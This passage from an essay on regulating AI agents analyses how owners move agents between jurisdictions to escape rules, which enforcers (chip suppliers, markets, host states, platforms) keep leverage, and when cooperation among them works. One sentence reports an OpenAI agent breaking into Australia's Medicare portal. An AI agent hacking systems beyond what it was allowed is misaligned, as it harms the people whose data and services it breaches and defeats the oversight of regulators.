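An owner can run copies of an agent under different rules, so they don't have to choose between staying in a jurisdiction and leaving it. One copy of the hotel-review agent could follow EU law and serve customers in Spain, while another ignored EU law and served customers in Brazil. EU rules would still protect the Spanish customers but would not affect the business in Brazil.

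Firms do this less often when a second version is expensive. After the EU required phones to use USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues cite this as an example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow one market's strict rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making several versions of a product. An agent's owner can often make a second version by changing its instructions or adding a filter, so the Brussels effect will probably be weaker for agents than for phones. The effect could still apply to rules about how developers train a model, since training a second large model is very expensive.

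An enforcer that protects its own customers this way can still be harmed by the other copies. The OpenAI agent wasn't selling anything in Australia when it broke into the Medicare portal, so a law covering only products on the Australian market might not have applied to it.

### Crowding and threats

The moving cost m would also rise if many owners left at once, because they would be bidding for servers in a permissive country with enough spare chips for only a small share of the world's agents. In the example, the agent whose owner and customers are abroad would no longer leave once its moving cost reached 8 a year, since 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. The enforcer might then keep many agents without doing anything.

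A government may also weaken its rules before anyone leaves, as Delaware did in 2025 to keep companies registered there. In the example, the government could keep the most mobile agent by cutting the cost of the rule from 10 to 3. If it can't tell which agents are mobile, it has to make the same concession to owners who would have stayed anyway. Those owners have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave.

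Australia faced a version of this pressure over copyright. In written submissions to the joint committee, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Australia would have to change its copyright laws to encourage companies to build data centres and train models there. Organisations representing writers and musicians replied that AI companies should pay for the work they use. Reuters reported that by November the government had refused to exempt the companies and had told them to negotiate licences. The companies could bargain without moving anything, because they could decide not to invest. Anthropic's envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the Sydney hearing that the company had "never tried to dictate" Australia's copyright laws.

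A government can also try to increase V. Information Age reports that Australian cybersecurity agencies want leading AI companies to train models in the country so that the government gains "access and influence". A company with a large data center near Sydney would have more to lose by ignoring an Australian order than one that only sold subscriptions there. But the government may have to offer attractive terms, possibly including looser rules, to get the data center built.

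### What different enforcers can still hold

V depends on who is enforcing the rule. The same agent may have nothing left in the country where it used to run but earn most of its income in another.

| Enforcer | What it can still hold after a self-hosted agent moves | When it holds little |
|---|---|---|
| State that controls the supply of chips | New chips for the data centers that host the agent | The agent runs on old chips or a gaming card |
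| Large market | Sales to local customers and the payments they make | The customers are elsewhere or buy in secret |
| Host state, where the server was | Any deposit or equipment that the owner left behind | The owner rented the server and took everything else |
| Owner's home state | The owner's property and freedom | The owner is unknown or the state doesn't want to act |
| Private platform | The agent's account, its customer record and any balance | The agent can earn as much on a rival platform |

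A host state usually loses the most when an agent leaves. Its power over the server is complete but ends as soon as the owner deletes the last local copy. The new host can seize the new server, and it can also change its terms after the agent arrives, as Sealand did with HavenCo.

A country with a large market keeps its power over an AI agent's owner for as long as the owner wants customers there. If the agent's customers are scattered across many small countries, the owner's home state is best placed to stop the agent because it can punish the owner directly. But that state may have little interest in doing so if the victims are all foreigners.

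The United States can refuse to supply chips to an entire data center, but doing so to punish one agent would also hurt every other customer there. It would do better to threaten the data center's supply and let the operator remove the agent. That takes time, and the agent could keep running on chips the operator already has.

A private platform can act faster than any state. A booking site that discovers false reviews can close the agent's account everywhere it operates the same day, without going to court. But it can take only what the agent has on that platform, and a platform that earns a commission on every sale may prefer not to investigate closely.

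### When enforcers act together

An owner who has escaped one enforcer may still depend on others. If they agree to act on one another's orders, the owner has to count everything that any of them can reach. The test becomes:

c > m + ρ₁V₁ + ρ₂V₂ + …

with one pair of terms for each enforcer. No income should appear twice, even if both a government and a payment company could block it.

The self-hosted agent left because the first enforcer could reach only 4 of its value. If a second country, where the agent earns 12, and a payment company that handles another 4 agreed to enforce the same rule, the enforcers could reach 20. With ρ still at 0.5, the total would be 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, so the agent would stay. If only the payment company joined, the enforcers could reach just 8. Even if the owner were certain to lose all 8, the total would be 9, and the agent would still leave. An agreement that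 leaves out the agent's main market may therefore achieve very little.

Partners can also raise ρ by sharing evidence or overruling a member that is too lenient. Lancieri and colleagues accuse technology companies of capturing Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many American companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In 2023 the regulator planned to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but didn't plan to fine it. The board of Europe's privacy regulators overruled it, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

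EU members had already agreed to follow that board's decisions. Countries with different laws and interests will find it harder to cooperate. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects governments to form clubs with countries that share their interests, but also expects competition over AI to push them apart. Lancieri and colleagues predict on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, that governments will insist on their own rules for computing power and training data and cooperate on narrower matters.

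A country can profit from staying outside the club, since it may attract the agents that the members drive away. The members could respond by refusing to buy from agents hosted there, but they would first need to find out where an agent runs. That is difficult if its owner routes its traffic through another country.

Governments have more reason to cooperate against hacking and fraud, because an agent that steals from one country's residents can steal from another's. Australia and the United States have joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, whose members help each other gather evidence. Australia could have used the convention to ask for American help with the Medicare case, but its police had not opened an investigation.
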